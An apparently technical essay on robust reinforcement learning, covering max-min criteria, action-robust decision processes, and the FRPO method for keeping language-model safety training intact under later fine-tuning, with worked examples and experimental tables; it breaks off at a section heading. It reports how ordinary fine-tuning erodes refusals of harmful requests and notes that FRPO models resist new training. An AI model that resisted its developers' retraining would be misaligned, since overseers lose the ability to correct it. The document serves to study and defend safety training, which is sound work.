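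The rule is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, as though nature were an opponent. Robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, later applied the same rule to design and planning problems with uncertain data, such as designing a bridge to hold under every load in a specified set.

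In 2005 Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended the max-min rule to decision processes whose transition probabilities are uncertain. In these robust Markov decision processes, an adversary picks the worst probabilities from a given set. If its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a property called rectangularity, the problem can be solved backwards from later states to earlier ones, like an ordinary decision process. Rectangularity fails when, for example, a robot's unknown mass affects its transitions in every state, and the problem is then much harder in general.

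Tessler and colleagues object that it is often unclear where the set of possible models should come from and whether the method extends to neural networks. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) adds that the method requires too much computation for large state and action spaces, so practitioners usually inject perturbations during training instead.

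### Averages, tie-breaks and trembling hands

One alternative is to maximise the average return over the neighbourhood. This requires a probability distribution over perturbations, which the max-min criterion does not need. Domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics, takes this approach, training one policy across many randomly varied simulations. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, distinguish it from robust reinforcement learning for this reason.

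If the robot slips in one of four directions at random, only a quarter of its slips beside the cliff are fatal. The average criterion then switches to the long route at a slip rate of about 0.73 per cent, four times the max-min figure. The criteria disagree at slip rates between these two. At 0.5 per cent, the short route returns 8.6 on average and 4.6 in the worst case, while the long route returns 8 in both. The choice of distribution also matters, though only slightly here. If a bent wheel made all slips in a run go in the same direction, chosen at random for each run, the average criterion would switch at 0.75 per cent.

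A designer can also use stability only as a tie-breaker, by first finding the policies with the highest nominal return and then choosing the one that loses least as the perturbation shrinks to zero. This never lowers the nominal return, but it protects against perturbation only when policies tie for the highest. The short route has a nominal return of 10 and the long one 8, so the rule chooses the short route at any slip rate. If both had a return of 8, it would choose the long route.

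In a finite task with mixture perturbations, once a is small enough, the max-min criterion only breaks ties between policies with the highest nominal return, because a policy with a lower nominal return can no longer make up the difference by being more stable. In the example, this happens when a is below 0.18 per cent. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near-ties may be common, since Rahn and colleagues found policies with similar returns and very different neighbourhoods. A practical version would therefore choose the most stable policy whose return is within a small tolerance of the best, such as 1 per cent.

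Vanishing errors have a well-known precedent in game theory, the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. An equilibrium is perfect in this sense if each player's strategy remains a best reply along some sequence of errors that shrinks to zero. Suppose two players each choose top or bottom, and both earn 1 if both choose top and 0 otherwise. Both choosing bottom is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance, say one in a thousand, that the other player chooses top by mistake, choosing top earns 0.001 on average and choosing bottom earns nothing, so this equilibrium isn't perfect.

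Unlike reward stability, this test accepts a strategy that is still a best reply when others err, even if those errors greatly reduce the reward. The strategy also has to pass for only one pattern of vanishing errors, whereas the max-min criterion is based on the worst pattern of a fixed size. In a game with one player and one decision, every optimal choice passes because there is nobody else to err.

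Selten's test accounts for a player's own mistakes only in games with several moves, where it treats each decision point as a separate player. A robot choosing between the two routes then has to allow for mistakes it might make later. If both routes gave a reward of 8, only the long one would be perfect. With a reward of 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one, the short route is perfect, because the mistakes in Selten's test eventually become too small to matter.

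### Action-robust decision processes

Tessler and colleagues (2019) apply the max-min criterion both to the mixture neighbourhood and to shifts of the action. The solutions to the two versions have different properties, although the versions look similar.

In the mixture version, where the adversary acts with probability a, let W(s, x) be the value of action x in state s when the adversary stays active afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of the state. Then

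V(s) = (1 − a) max over x of W(s, x) + a min over y of W(s, y),

W(s, x) = r(s, x) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The agent's action appears only in the first term of V and the adversary's only in the second, because only one of them ever takes effect at a given step. The agent therefore can't gain by hiding its choice, and it may as well pick the best x every time, so some deterministic policy is optimal. For the same reason it makes no difference who moves first.

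Beside the cliff, the worst y is always the step over the edge, so V is (1 − a) times the value of the next step, minus 100a. Applying this rule ten times, starting from the final reward of 10, gives 110(1 − a)¹⁰ − 100, which is the earlier formula for the short route.

The equivalence with altered environments also follows from the mixture. The adversary changes the transition probabilities from P to (1 − a)P + aP′, where P′ gives the transition probabilities under its own policy, and it changes the reward in the same proportions. Its action in one state doesn't restrict its actions in others, so the set of environments is rectangular. The mixture version is therefore a robust decision process that can be solved state by state, and the designer only has to specify a, not a whole set of models.

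Shifting the action removes this separation. The machine carries out (1 − a)b + ab′, so the effect of the agent's choice b depends on the adversary's choice b′. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. If the agent always chooses 1 and a is at most one half, the adversary does best by choosing −1, which leaves a reward of (1 − 2a)². If the agent instead tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, and the adversary must choose before the coin lands, the expected reward is (1 − a)² + a²b′², which is at least (1 − a)². (The paper omits the square on b′ in this formula.) With a = 0.1, tossing the coin raises the guaranteed expected reward from 0.64 to 0.81.

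A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side is in a similar position, since a disturbance pushes it towards the obstacle only if it comes from the side the vehicle is on. But the advantage disappears if the adversary sees the result of the coin flip before pushing, and the agent is back at 0.64. A constant crosswind doesn't adapt to the policy, so there is little reason to randomise just to make the policy unpredictable.

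To find the robust policy for the mixture version, Tessler and colleagues alternate two steps. They first compute the agent's best policy against the current adversary, which is an ordinary decision problem. They then switch the adversary, in each state, to the action that looks worst for the agent under the current values. Each round multiplies the error in the value by at most γ. A softer variant, suited to gradient methods, moves the adversary only a fraction η of the way to its new policy, and the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to halve within 69 rounds for the full switch and within about 690 for η = 0.1. For shifted actions, the adversary's step is itself a small game, so the same procedure is only a heuristic.

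These steps require a known model of the environment. Liu and colleagues removed that requirement for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Their algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's value, which guides the agent, and a pessimistic one, which guides a simulated adversary. The gap between the two limits how far the current policy can be from the best robust one. The algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best robust return, up to logarithmic factors and for small ε. No algorithm can improve on this order even for ordinary reinforcement learning, so in theory protection against the mixture adversary requires hardly any more data. Liu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a general one for two-player games, whose bound is A times larger because it doesn't exploit the separation of the two terms.

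### When max-min changes nothing

If the agent makes only one choice, the same separation makes the mixture version pointless. Let r(y) be the reward of action y and r_min the lowest reward available. The perturbed policy earns (1 − a)J(π) + aJ(π′), and the adversary does the most damage by always taking the worst action. The worst-case return of π is therefore

(1 − a) J(π) + a r_min.

The second term is the same for every π, so as long as a is below 1, the policy with the highest nominal return also has the highest worst-case return. Averaging over random interference replaces r_min with another constant, so the ranking stays the same. If the situation varies, as it does from prompt to prompt, the constant becomes an average over situations, which still doesn't depend on the policy. Max-min training against this neighbourhood would be wasted effort for a language model whose whole response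 counts as one action.

The optimal policy also stays optimal when perturbations are limited to a total variation ball, although the ranking of the other policies may change. The adversary can move a share ε of the probability to the worst action, which earns r_min, and the remaining 1 − ε earns at most r_max, the highest reward available. No policy can therefore guarantee more than (1 − ε)r_max + ε r_min, and a policy that always takes the best action achieves this bound.

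This result can fail under constraints. Suppose a limit on the distance from the reference policy rules out always giving the best response and leaves two policies. Policy A always earns 0.80, while policy B earns 1 with probability 0.81 and 0 otherwise, so B has the higher nominal return. If an adversary moves a tenth of the probability to a response worth 0, A still earns 0.72 but B earns only 0.71, because the adversary takes the probability from B's best response. Under the mixture, interference takes probability from good and bad responses in proportion, and B stays ahead by 0.729 to 0.72. A limit that applies only to the agent's policy never changes the ranking under the mixture.

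By contrast, a limit on what the perturbed policy may do places a stricter limit on the trained policy. If a harmful response may occur at most 5 per cent of the time even after an adversary takes over 1 per cent of choices, the trained policy can produce it at most 4.04 per cent of the time. If the adversary controls more than 5 per cent of choices, no policy meets the limit.

With several steps, the adversary's term, min over y of W(s, y), depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions influence. The worst action loses the robot no reward on the long route but all of it beside the cliff. Under mixture perturbations, the max-min criterion helps only by leading the agent to avoid states where a single bad action loses a lot of reward. A language model can benefit in the same way if it acts over several turns, or if the interference affects individual tokens and one wrong token can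 spoil the rest.

Shifted actions can change which option the max-min criterion selects even when there is only one move. For example, a vehicle might earn 1 for passing through a narrow gap and 0.9 for passing through a wide one. If an adversary can push the vehicle far enough to miss the narrow gap but not the wide one, the criterion selects the wide gap.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tested both versions on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They started with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, and added a third network as the adversary. They tuned the settings on a one-legged hopping robot, trying values of a from 0.01 to 0.2 with five random seeds per configuration. The mixture version did best with a between 0.1 and 0.15. For shifted actions, small changes in the settings could change the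 results drastically, with no clear pattern. They then used a = 0.1 for the other robots without further tuning.

In most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG when random actions replaced some of the chosen ones or when the robot's mass changed. They also did better without any perturbation. The main exception was balancing a pole, where the mixture version did worse than ordinary DDPG, possibly because its adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. The paper shows the returns only as graphs.

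By definition, a robust policy can't have a higher nominal return than the nominal optimum. The robust policies' better results without perturbation therefore show that ordinary training hadn't found the optimum, and that the adversary helped the search. It helped partly through exploration, since the mixture version beat the baseline on the hopper even after the researchers removed all other exploration noise. When the adversary affected only the updates and not data collection, the mixture version lost its advantage, while the version with shifted actions kept most of its advantage. In theory, it shouldn't matter for the mixture version which side gets more updates, but in the experiment, training the adversary harder made the policies worse.

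The advantage without perturbation did not reappear in later experiments. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2019 methods with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and with a new method that has no adversary network. The new method trains a second value estimate that assumes the worst shift of limited size at every future step, and it finds that shift by gradient descent. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case estimates, with 40 to 60 per cent of the weight on the ordinary one. When the gradients of the two estimates conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other.

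The table gives the average return without perturbation and under the strongest attack tested, with at least ten seeds per method. For the 2019 methods, it gives the better of the two versions in each case.

| Robot | Plain TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | 2019 adversary | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
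| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

The trained adversary lowered the nominal return of every robot and removed most of it for the ant and the half-cheetah. It helped the hopper and the walker under attack. Under a somewhat weaker attack than the one in the table, the hopper earned 2,381 with adversarial training and 1,110 without. The comparison with 2019 isn't exact, because TD3 is a stronger baseline than DDPG and may leave less for an adversary to improve. Still, a policy that earns 705 where an ordinary one earns 5,548 has mostly failed to learn the task. Its low returns reflect the difficulty of training two networks against each other more than the max-min criterion itself.

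The worst-case estimate had the highest average in every cell of the table, including those without perturbation. Some margins are small compared with the variation between runs, particularly under the strongest attack. About half of the method's objective is the ordinary return, so its success supports a compromise between the two criteria more than pure max-min. Removing the correction for conflicting gradients reduced the ant's nominal return from 6,228 to 5,587, about what plain TD3 achieved.

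None of these neural-network methods has the convergence guarantees of the exact scheme. *Neetyabhas* (2026), which uses the shifted-action model in simulations of public policy, notes that no theoretical bounds apply once networks approximate the values and policies.

### Whether regularised training is already robust

Many algorithms add a regulariser to the reward, such as a bonus for random behaviour or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Two papers from 2021 prove that such training is already robust, but mainly to changes in the reward, which is a different problem from robustness to changes in the policy.

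*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) considers any objective that is concave in how often the policy visits each state and action. The paper shows that maximising such an objective is equivalent to a game against an adversary who replaces the reward r with another reward r′ and incurs a penalty for the difference. For every r′, the resulting policy's return under r′ is at least its value under the original objective minus the penalty for r′. No other policy has a better guarantee of this kind.

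They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. This result is weak for a bonus on randomness, because the worst-case reward then has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Along a run these terms cancel except for the first, so every policy earns the same return and is optimal for that reward. The guarantee is therefore more informative.

In the fork example, regularisation makes the robot more robust to an error in the reward but less robust to interference with its actions. Suppose the robot's objective is the reward minus half the KL divergence from a policy that picks left and right equally often. The best policy then goes left 88 per cent of the time, and under the worst-case reward both turns give a reward of 0.717. If the dock turned out to be on the right, this robot would still average 0.12, whereas a robot that always goes left would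 get nothing. But if an adversary takes over one turn in ten, the regularised robot averages 0.79 in the worst case and the other averages 0.90.

Eysenbach and Levine study the bonus for randomness used in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and reach a similar result for changes in the reward. Their set of alternative rewards depends on the policy, since the adversary can make larger changes in the states the policy visits most. Two policies with equal scores may therefore be protected against different changes.

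For changes in how the world responds, their theorem requires a different training reward. The agent has to maximise the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus a term for the unpredictability of the next state. The logarithm makes the agent cautious, because a fall from 2 to 1 lowers it as much as a fall from 20 to 10. This gives a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered worlds that grows as the policy becomes more random. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the protection requires a fairly large bonus. They also state that training on the original reward gives no such guarantee for that reward.

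In one of their demonstrations, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same path and almost always hit the obstacle, while the random policy used many paths, some of which still worked. Varied behaviour helped here because the environment had changed. It might not help beside a cliff, because an agent that controls its own randomness can avoid stepping over the edge and act randomly elsewhere, so it has little reason to keep its distance. Sarsa learned the safer path in the cliff walk because the agent there could not control its randomness.

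A more general objection to these results is that almost any sensible regulariser is the solution to some robust problem, which the theorem of Husain and colleagues comes close to proving. Calling a method robust is therefore almost uninformative unless its defenders say which changes it guards against and why those changes are likely.

The KL penalty in language-model training passes this test only as a guard against rewards that are too high for responses the reference model rarely gives. If the reference policy replaces the uniform one in the adversary's penalty, lowering a response's reward by 10β adds about 22,000β times the response's probability under the reference policy to that penalty. For a response with a probability of one in a million, this is only 0.022β, so the adversary can easily lower its reward. The KL penalty doesn't cover later fine-tuning.

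### Whether to plan for an adversary

Most perturbations are not adversarial, and planning for an adversary can sacrifice a lot of reward, as it does for a robot that slips at random at a rate between 0.18 and 0.73 per cent. The max-min criterion also scores a policy only by its worst neighbour, so it can rank a policy low because of a perturbation that will never happen. When the adversary is strong enough to ruin every policy, all policies get the same score, and the criterion provides no basis for choosing between them.

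Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, make this case for language models that act over many steps. They call protection against every perturbation in a given radius overly restrictive in practice. Their alternative allows the return to fall more than ε below its average over perturbations with probability at most β. This is a compromise between the worst case and the average, but it compares each perturbed policy with the other perturbed policies rather than with the original. If every perturbation destroyed the policy completely, the returns would all equal their average and the policy would count as robust. The definition therefore needs a separate requirement that the average itself is high.

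The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They added noise to the model's internal channels during training in three ways: random noise of equal strength in every channel, adversarial noise in the direction that increases the training loss, and random noise that is weaker in the channels to which training is most sensitive. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three seeds.

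| Test condition | No training noise | Equal random noise | Adversarial noise | Sensitivity-scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 57.0 | 50.6 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| Random channel noise | 18.7 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 30.1 |
| 20% of channels removed | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Weights stored in 6 bits | 45.2 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Adversarial noise gave worse results than no noise in every row, but so did equal random noise. The absence of an adversary therefore doesn't fully explain the last method's success. It seems to matter more that the agent can still learn under the noise. Adversarial noise of the same size as the random noise made training collapse, and the researchers had to reduce it. Their theory also supports this explanation. An update is guaranteed to help under at least 95 per cent of perturbations if a lower bound on its average benefit is at least 4.4 times the benefit's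 standard deviation, so noise that makes the benefit vary widely soon breaks the guarantee. The evidence is limited to one small model and three runs per method.

The main argument against the average criterion is that it depends on a distribution that may be unknown. The worst-case return is a lower bound on the average return under any distribution over the neighbourhood. An average over random directions can also hide a rare direction in which return falls steeply, and fine-tuning might follow that direction even though it is neither random nor hostile.

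Human behaviour also falls between worst-case and random perturbation. *Neetyabhas* uses the adversary to represent people who break lockdown rules or refuse vaccines. These people act against the policymaker's directive for their own reasons and don't coordinate to produce the worst possible outcome, but their behaviour is too systematic to model well as independent random noise.

Another reply is that the designer can give the adversary a smaller budget. In the two-route example, an adversary with a slip rate of a/4 leads to the same choice as random slips at rate a. But the correct reduction depends on the task. If only one direction in a hundred were fatal, the adversary's rate would have to be a hundredth of the random one, and a designer who knew such proportions everywhere could compute the average directly.

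Protection against an adversary may also help against ordinary noise. For all four robots in Nie and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained with the worst-case estimate had higher average returns under random shifts than those trained on random noise. The averages were 5,793 versus 4,766 for the ant and 3,433 versus 2,814 for the hopper. The same policies also did better without any perturbation, so part of the difference probably comes from better training overall. The result is still evidence that a method doesn't have to train on the kind of noise it will face.

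## Maximising the worst reward in a KL neighbourhood of a language model

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, max-min training against a mixture or a total variation ball selects the same best policy as ordinary reward training, unless something limits the available policies. In practice, the KL penalty does this by keeping the model near its reference policy. In February 2026, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which combines that penalty with a max-min objective over a KL ball. The ball represents the policies that later fine-tuning could produce, and the objective reduces to a formula that a modified GRPO can optimise.

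### From the KL ball to entropic risk

FRPO concerns three policies in a row: the reference policy, the policy π that reward training produces from it, and the policy Q that somebody later makes by fine-tuning π. The problem is

max over π of { min over Q of E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || reference) },

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from Q, and r is its reward. Q may be any policy that satisfies

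E_x[ KL(Q(· | x) || π(· | x)) ] ≤ ρ,

so the limit applies to the average over prompts.

To solve the inner problem, hold π fixed and charge the adversary a price λ for each unit of KL. The adversary then minimises E_Q[r] + λ KL(Q || π), and on each prompt the minimum is at

Q*(y | x) = π(y | x) e^(−r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_π[ e^(−r(x, y)/λ) ].

The worst policy is π with its responses reweighted towards low rewards. At λ = 0.5, the reweighting multiplies the probability of a response with reward 0, relative to one with reward 1, by about 7.4.

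From this formula, ln(Q*/π) equals −r/λ − ln Z. Substituting it into the adversary's objective makes the rewards cancel and leaves −λ ln Z(x), or written out,

−λ ln E_π[ e^(−r/λ) ].

This quantity is the entropic risk, an average of the rewards that gives extra weight to low ones. It approaches the ordinary mean as λ grows, and the lowest reward π can produce on that prompt as λ approaches zero.

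The worst-case return for a given radius is then

max over λ of { E_x[ −λ ln Z(x) ] − λρ }.

The λ that attains the maximum is the rate at which the worst-case return falls as ρ increases. The same λ applies to every prompt because the adversary has one KL budget for all prompts and allocates it where it lowers the return most.

Sabbaghi and colleagues do not compute λ from ρ. They treat it as a setting to tune by experiment, which makes λρ a constant that they can drop. FRPO therefore maximises

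E_x[ −λ ln E_π e^(−r/λ) ] − β KL(π || reference).

For large λ, the entropic risk is approximately the mean reward minus the variance divided by 2λ. With the best λ, which is then the standard deviation divided by √(2ρ), the worst-case return becomes approximately

E[r] − √(2ρ Var(r)).

The variance here is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A model that always scores 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another has no variance in this sense. When ρ = 0, the best λ is infinite and the objective is the one GRPO maximises.

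*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also derives the entropic risk, but from uncertainty about what reward a given response should get. It lets an adversary change that reward, subject to a KL penalty. The average is therefore over possible rewards for one response, whereas FRPO averages over possible responses with known rewards. So a method can use the entropic risk without protecting against fine-tuning.

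### A policy that rarely fails and a policy that never does

Suppose policy A earns 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while policy B always earns 0.97. At ρ = 0.05, the adversary can raise A's failure rate from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, which lowers its expected return to 0.945. It cannot lower B's return, because B always earns the same reward. The max-min criterion therefore selects B, as it does for any radius above about 0.013.

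| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Worst case at ρ = 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.970 |
| Mean minus √(2ρ × variance) | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 2 | 0.987 | 0.970 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.57 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.970 |

The approximation ranks the two correctly but understates A's loss, because a reward with rare, total failures is very far from a bell curve. A KL radius of 4.6 is enough to turn a 1 per cent chance of failure into a certainty, so the true worst-case reward is 0, but the approximation still gives 0.69.

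The row for λ = 0.57 shows a side effect of fixing λ in advance. This is in theory the right λ for A at ρ = 0.05, yet A scores higher than B. The fixed-λ score omits the term λρ, which is 0.029 for A but zero for B, because B's best λ is zero. FRPO ranks B first only when λ is below about 0.51. A fixed λ gives the max-min answer if it is the right λ for the winning policy, but nobody knows that policy before training, which is a reason to tune λ by experiment.

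The average over prompts matters less than it may seem to. If a hundred prompts all behave like A, an adversary with an average budget of 0.05 could use nearly all of it to make one prompt fail for certain, but this lowers the average return by only 0.01, compared with 0.045 if the budget is spread evenly. The max-min criterion therefore usually guards against a policy that is slightly worse on every prompt, although fine-tuning on a narrow task may well produce one whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

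### The algorithm

Training proceeds as in GRPO, with groups of eight responses in these experiments. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its advantage A_i. FRPO uses the coefficient

λ(1 − w_i), where w_i = e^(−A_i/λ) divided by the group's average of e^(−A_i/λ).

When λ is large, w_i is close to 1 − A_i/λ and the coefficient is close to A_i. Sampling and scoring take most of the computing time and are unchanged, so the method adds almost no computation.

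The 1 in the coefficient comes from a correction called the baseline. Without it, the objective gives each response a coefficient of −λw_i, which is always negative. Suppose seven responses in a group refuse a harmful request and earn 1, and one complies and earns 0. At λ = 0.2, the coefficients are −0.01 for each refusal and −1.53 for the compliant response, so training lowers the probability of the good responses too and shifts that probability to unsampled responses. The baseline adds λ to every coefficient, which makes them 0.19 and −1.33. This doesn't change the expected gradient, but it has a large effect in a finite sample. When Sabbaghi and colleagues tested training without the baseline, the model ended up choosing tokens at random.

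A second correction deals with the logarithm. The average of e^(−A/λ) over eight responses is an unbiased estimate, but its logarithm isn't, and the error in the gradient shrinks only in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. The jackknife, an old statistical method, estimates this error by leaving out each response in turn:

G ln Ẑ − ((G − 1)/G) × (sum over j of ln Ẑ without response j).

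The remaining error shrinks as 1/G². Omitting the jackknife left the training curves looking the same, but later fine-tuning made the model trained without it more harmful than the corrected one. The usual monitoring would therefore not reveal the mistake.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, FRPO's coefficients within a group are proportional to GRPO's advantages, so FRPO changes only how much each prompt counts. The table gives the factor by which FRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages, before the jackknife correction.

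| Failures among eight responses | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

In this case, FRPO is GRPO with more weight on prompts the model nearly always gets right and less on prompts it mostly fails. The difference is large at λ = 0.2 and fairly small at λ = 2.

### Safety after further training

The main safety experiments used Mistral-v0.1-Instruct, which has no built-in safeguards, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained each with GRPO and with FRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They scored responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless ones for helpfulness, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. They adjusted β so that every model ended with a per-token KL of about 0.1 from its reference policy. All the models reached similar safety rewards, with GRPO negligibly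 ahead, but FRPO led to higher rewards on harmless prompts. This is probably because an unnecessary refusal gets a low reward in a group of high ones, and FRPO penalises such responses most.

They then fine-tuned the models without any special precautions. The first two tests used supervised training, one on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, and the other on the GSM8K maths problems. In the third, they used GRPO to train the models to be more helpful on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They measured safety by the refusal rate on HarmBench and the harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests, and averaged each measure over three runs. They present the results in graphs.

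On Alpaca, the ranking of the models changed as they moved away from their starting points. At small KL, GRPO had the highest safety reward, because it maximises the average reward at the starting point. At larger KL, it fell below the FRPO models. For Mistral, λ = 0.2 began slightly below λ = 0.5 and later overtook it, though values below 0.2 did worse. The theory predicts this crossing, because a larger radius calls for a smaller λ, and the crossing is better evidence for the mechanism than a higher reward at a single KL would be.

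The researchers chose λ = 0.2 by looking at safety after the Alpaca run, so the Alpaca scores make the method look somewhat better than it is. They kept that value for GSM8K, which makes it the fairer test. FRPO again kept more of the safety training, with a larger advantage on Mistral than on Qwen. Mistral lost safety faster under every method, and Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest this is because its weakness at maths produced stronger training signals.

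Mistral learned the new task after either kind of safety training, so a failure to learn does not explain any safety it retained. The GSM8K score rose from 48.4 to 55.5 per cent for the model trained with GRPO and from 48.7 to 56.2 for the one trained with FRPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they finished at 54.1 and 54.2 respectively. Both models' scores fell on HumanEval, a coding test, to 24.4.

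In ordinary fine-tuning runs, the KL from the starting model was about 0.02 to 0.3 per token. When Sabbaghi and colleagues raised the learning rate on Alpaca tenfold, safety fell slightly further and helpfulness fell much more. They take this as support for the KL ball, arguing that moving outside it in training ruins the model for most purposes. But that damage may not matter to someone who only wants harmful answers.

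FRPO did less well on the UltraFeedback test. The prompts in this test reward long and detailed answers, and as the models learned to write them, their answers to harmful requests became more detailed too. FRPO with a smaller λ stayed safer but gained less helpfulness, while GRPO and FRPO with λ = 2 were the most helpful and the least safe. Among GRPO and the four FRPO models, with λ from 2 down to 0.2, no model was both safer and more helpful than another. So when the new task conflicts with the old reward, a model trained with FRPO keeps more of the old reward and gains less on the new task. A developer who wanted the new behaviour would experience this as resistance to training.

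### Mathematics after training on code

In the mathematics experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 56.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems, and trained it on the harder levels of the MATH set. A correct final answer supplied 80 per cent of the reward and proper formatting the other 20. They then fine-tuned every resulting model on 25,000 examples of code, using LoRA because full fine-tuning had caused a substantial drop in their first trials. MBPP+ is a test of short Python programs.

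| Maths training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ before | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 ± 2 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 ± 3 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 ± 3 | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 ± 2 | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 ± 2 | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 ± 2 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 ± 4 | 57.1 | 61.7 |
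| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 ± 3 | 57.7 | 61.7 |

With λ = 2, the model finished 22 percentage points above GRPO. The paper reports this as 22 per cent, but the gain is 52 per cent relative to GRPO's 42.3. The coding scores are nearly the same in every row, so the model retained more maths without learning less coding. GRPO's model lost 31 points, almost twice what its maths training had added, and ended well below the model without that training.

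Picking the best of seven settings inflates the result compared with fixing one beforehand, but this explains only part of the gain, because the median FRPO result, 59.3, is still 17 points above GRPO. A more serious worry is that the score varies erratically with λ. It rises by 16 points between λ = 10 and λ = 4, falls by nearly 10 between 1 and 0.5, and then rises again. The three seeds behind each figure vary only the fine-tuning, so the error bars omit variation between maths training runs, which could be large.

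The jump is also hard to explain because the algorithm changes so little there. If rewards were 0 or 1, λ = 4 would change a prompt's weight by only about a tenth in either direction compared with GRPO. It would be surprising, though not impossible, for so mild a reweighting to save 19 points. The λ = 10 model was trained with the FRPO code and lost almost as much as GRPO did, so the gain at λ = 4 does not come from an incidental difference between the two programs. Repeating the maths training several times at λ = 2 and with GRPO would resolve most of the doubt. A third set of runs, which weighted prompts by their success rate without reference to any worst case, would test whether the max-min derivation matters or only the weighting.

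### Why the penalty does so much of the work

On any one prompt, E_π[e^(−r/λ)] is a linear function of the response probabilities, and −λ times its logarithm is convex. A convex function on a set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is a policy that always gives the same response. The best such policy always gives a response with the highest reward, which also solves ordinary reward maximisation. So if the policy could be set freely on each prompt and there were no KL penalty, FRPO and GRPO would have the same optimum. The methods differ only because the penalty, the limits of a shared network or training ending too soon keeps the model from reaching that optimum.

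With the penalty, GRPO's optimum is proportional to reference(y) × e^(r/β). Any optimum of FRPO has the same form, with r replaced by −λe^(−r/λ)/Z. This term rises steeply at low rewards and is almost flat at high ones. At λ = 0.2, it increases 55 times as much when a response's reward rises from 0 to 0.2 as when it rises from 0.8 to 1. If the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference, FRPO therefore uses that movement to remove bad responses, whereas GRPO uses more of it to improve good ones.

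If the distance allowed is too small, there is little room for either. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that models with a smaller β, and so a larger KL from the reference, kept more of their safety reward after fine-tuning. But a smaller β also tends to make the output less varied, as does convexity. The researchers allowed only values of β that preserved helpfulness and left the randomness of the output roughly unchanged. This precaution is sensible, but it isn't part of the objective, which has no term to discourage concentration.

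Concentration matters because the definition of stability does not account for it. A policy that gives one fixed refusal to every harmful request counts as perfectly stable, like the robot that always goes left. For a real model, the objective improves gradually as a bad response becomes less likely, because the adversary needs more KL to make that response certain. It needs 4.6 nats if the response has a probability of 1 per cent, and 13.8 if the probability is one in a million.

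*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) studies why safety training with fixed refusals is fragile when the model is later fine-tuned on harmless data. It looks for the cause in properties of the refusals, such as their variety, length and predictability. The paper covers supervised and preference training, not FRPO. Still, if uniform refusals are easy to lose, a model could have almost no variance in its safety reward and yet be close to policies with low reward. Measuring how varied FRPO's refusals are before and after fine-tuning would show whether it has this problem.

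### Failures too rare for eight samples

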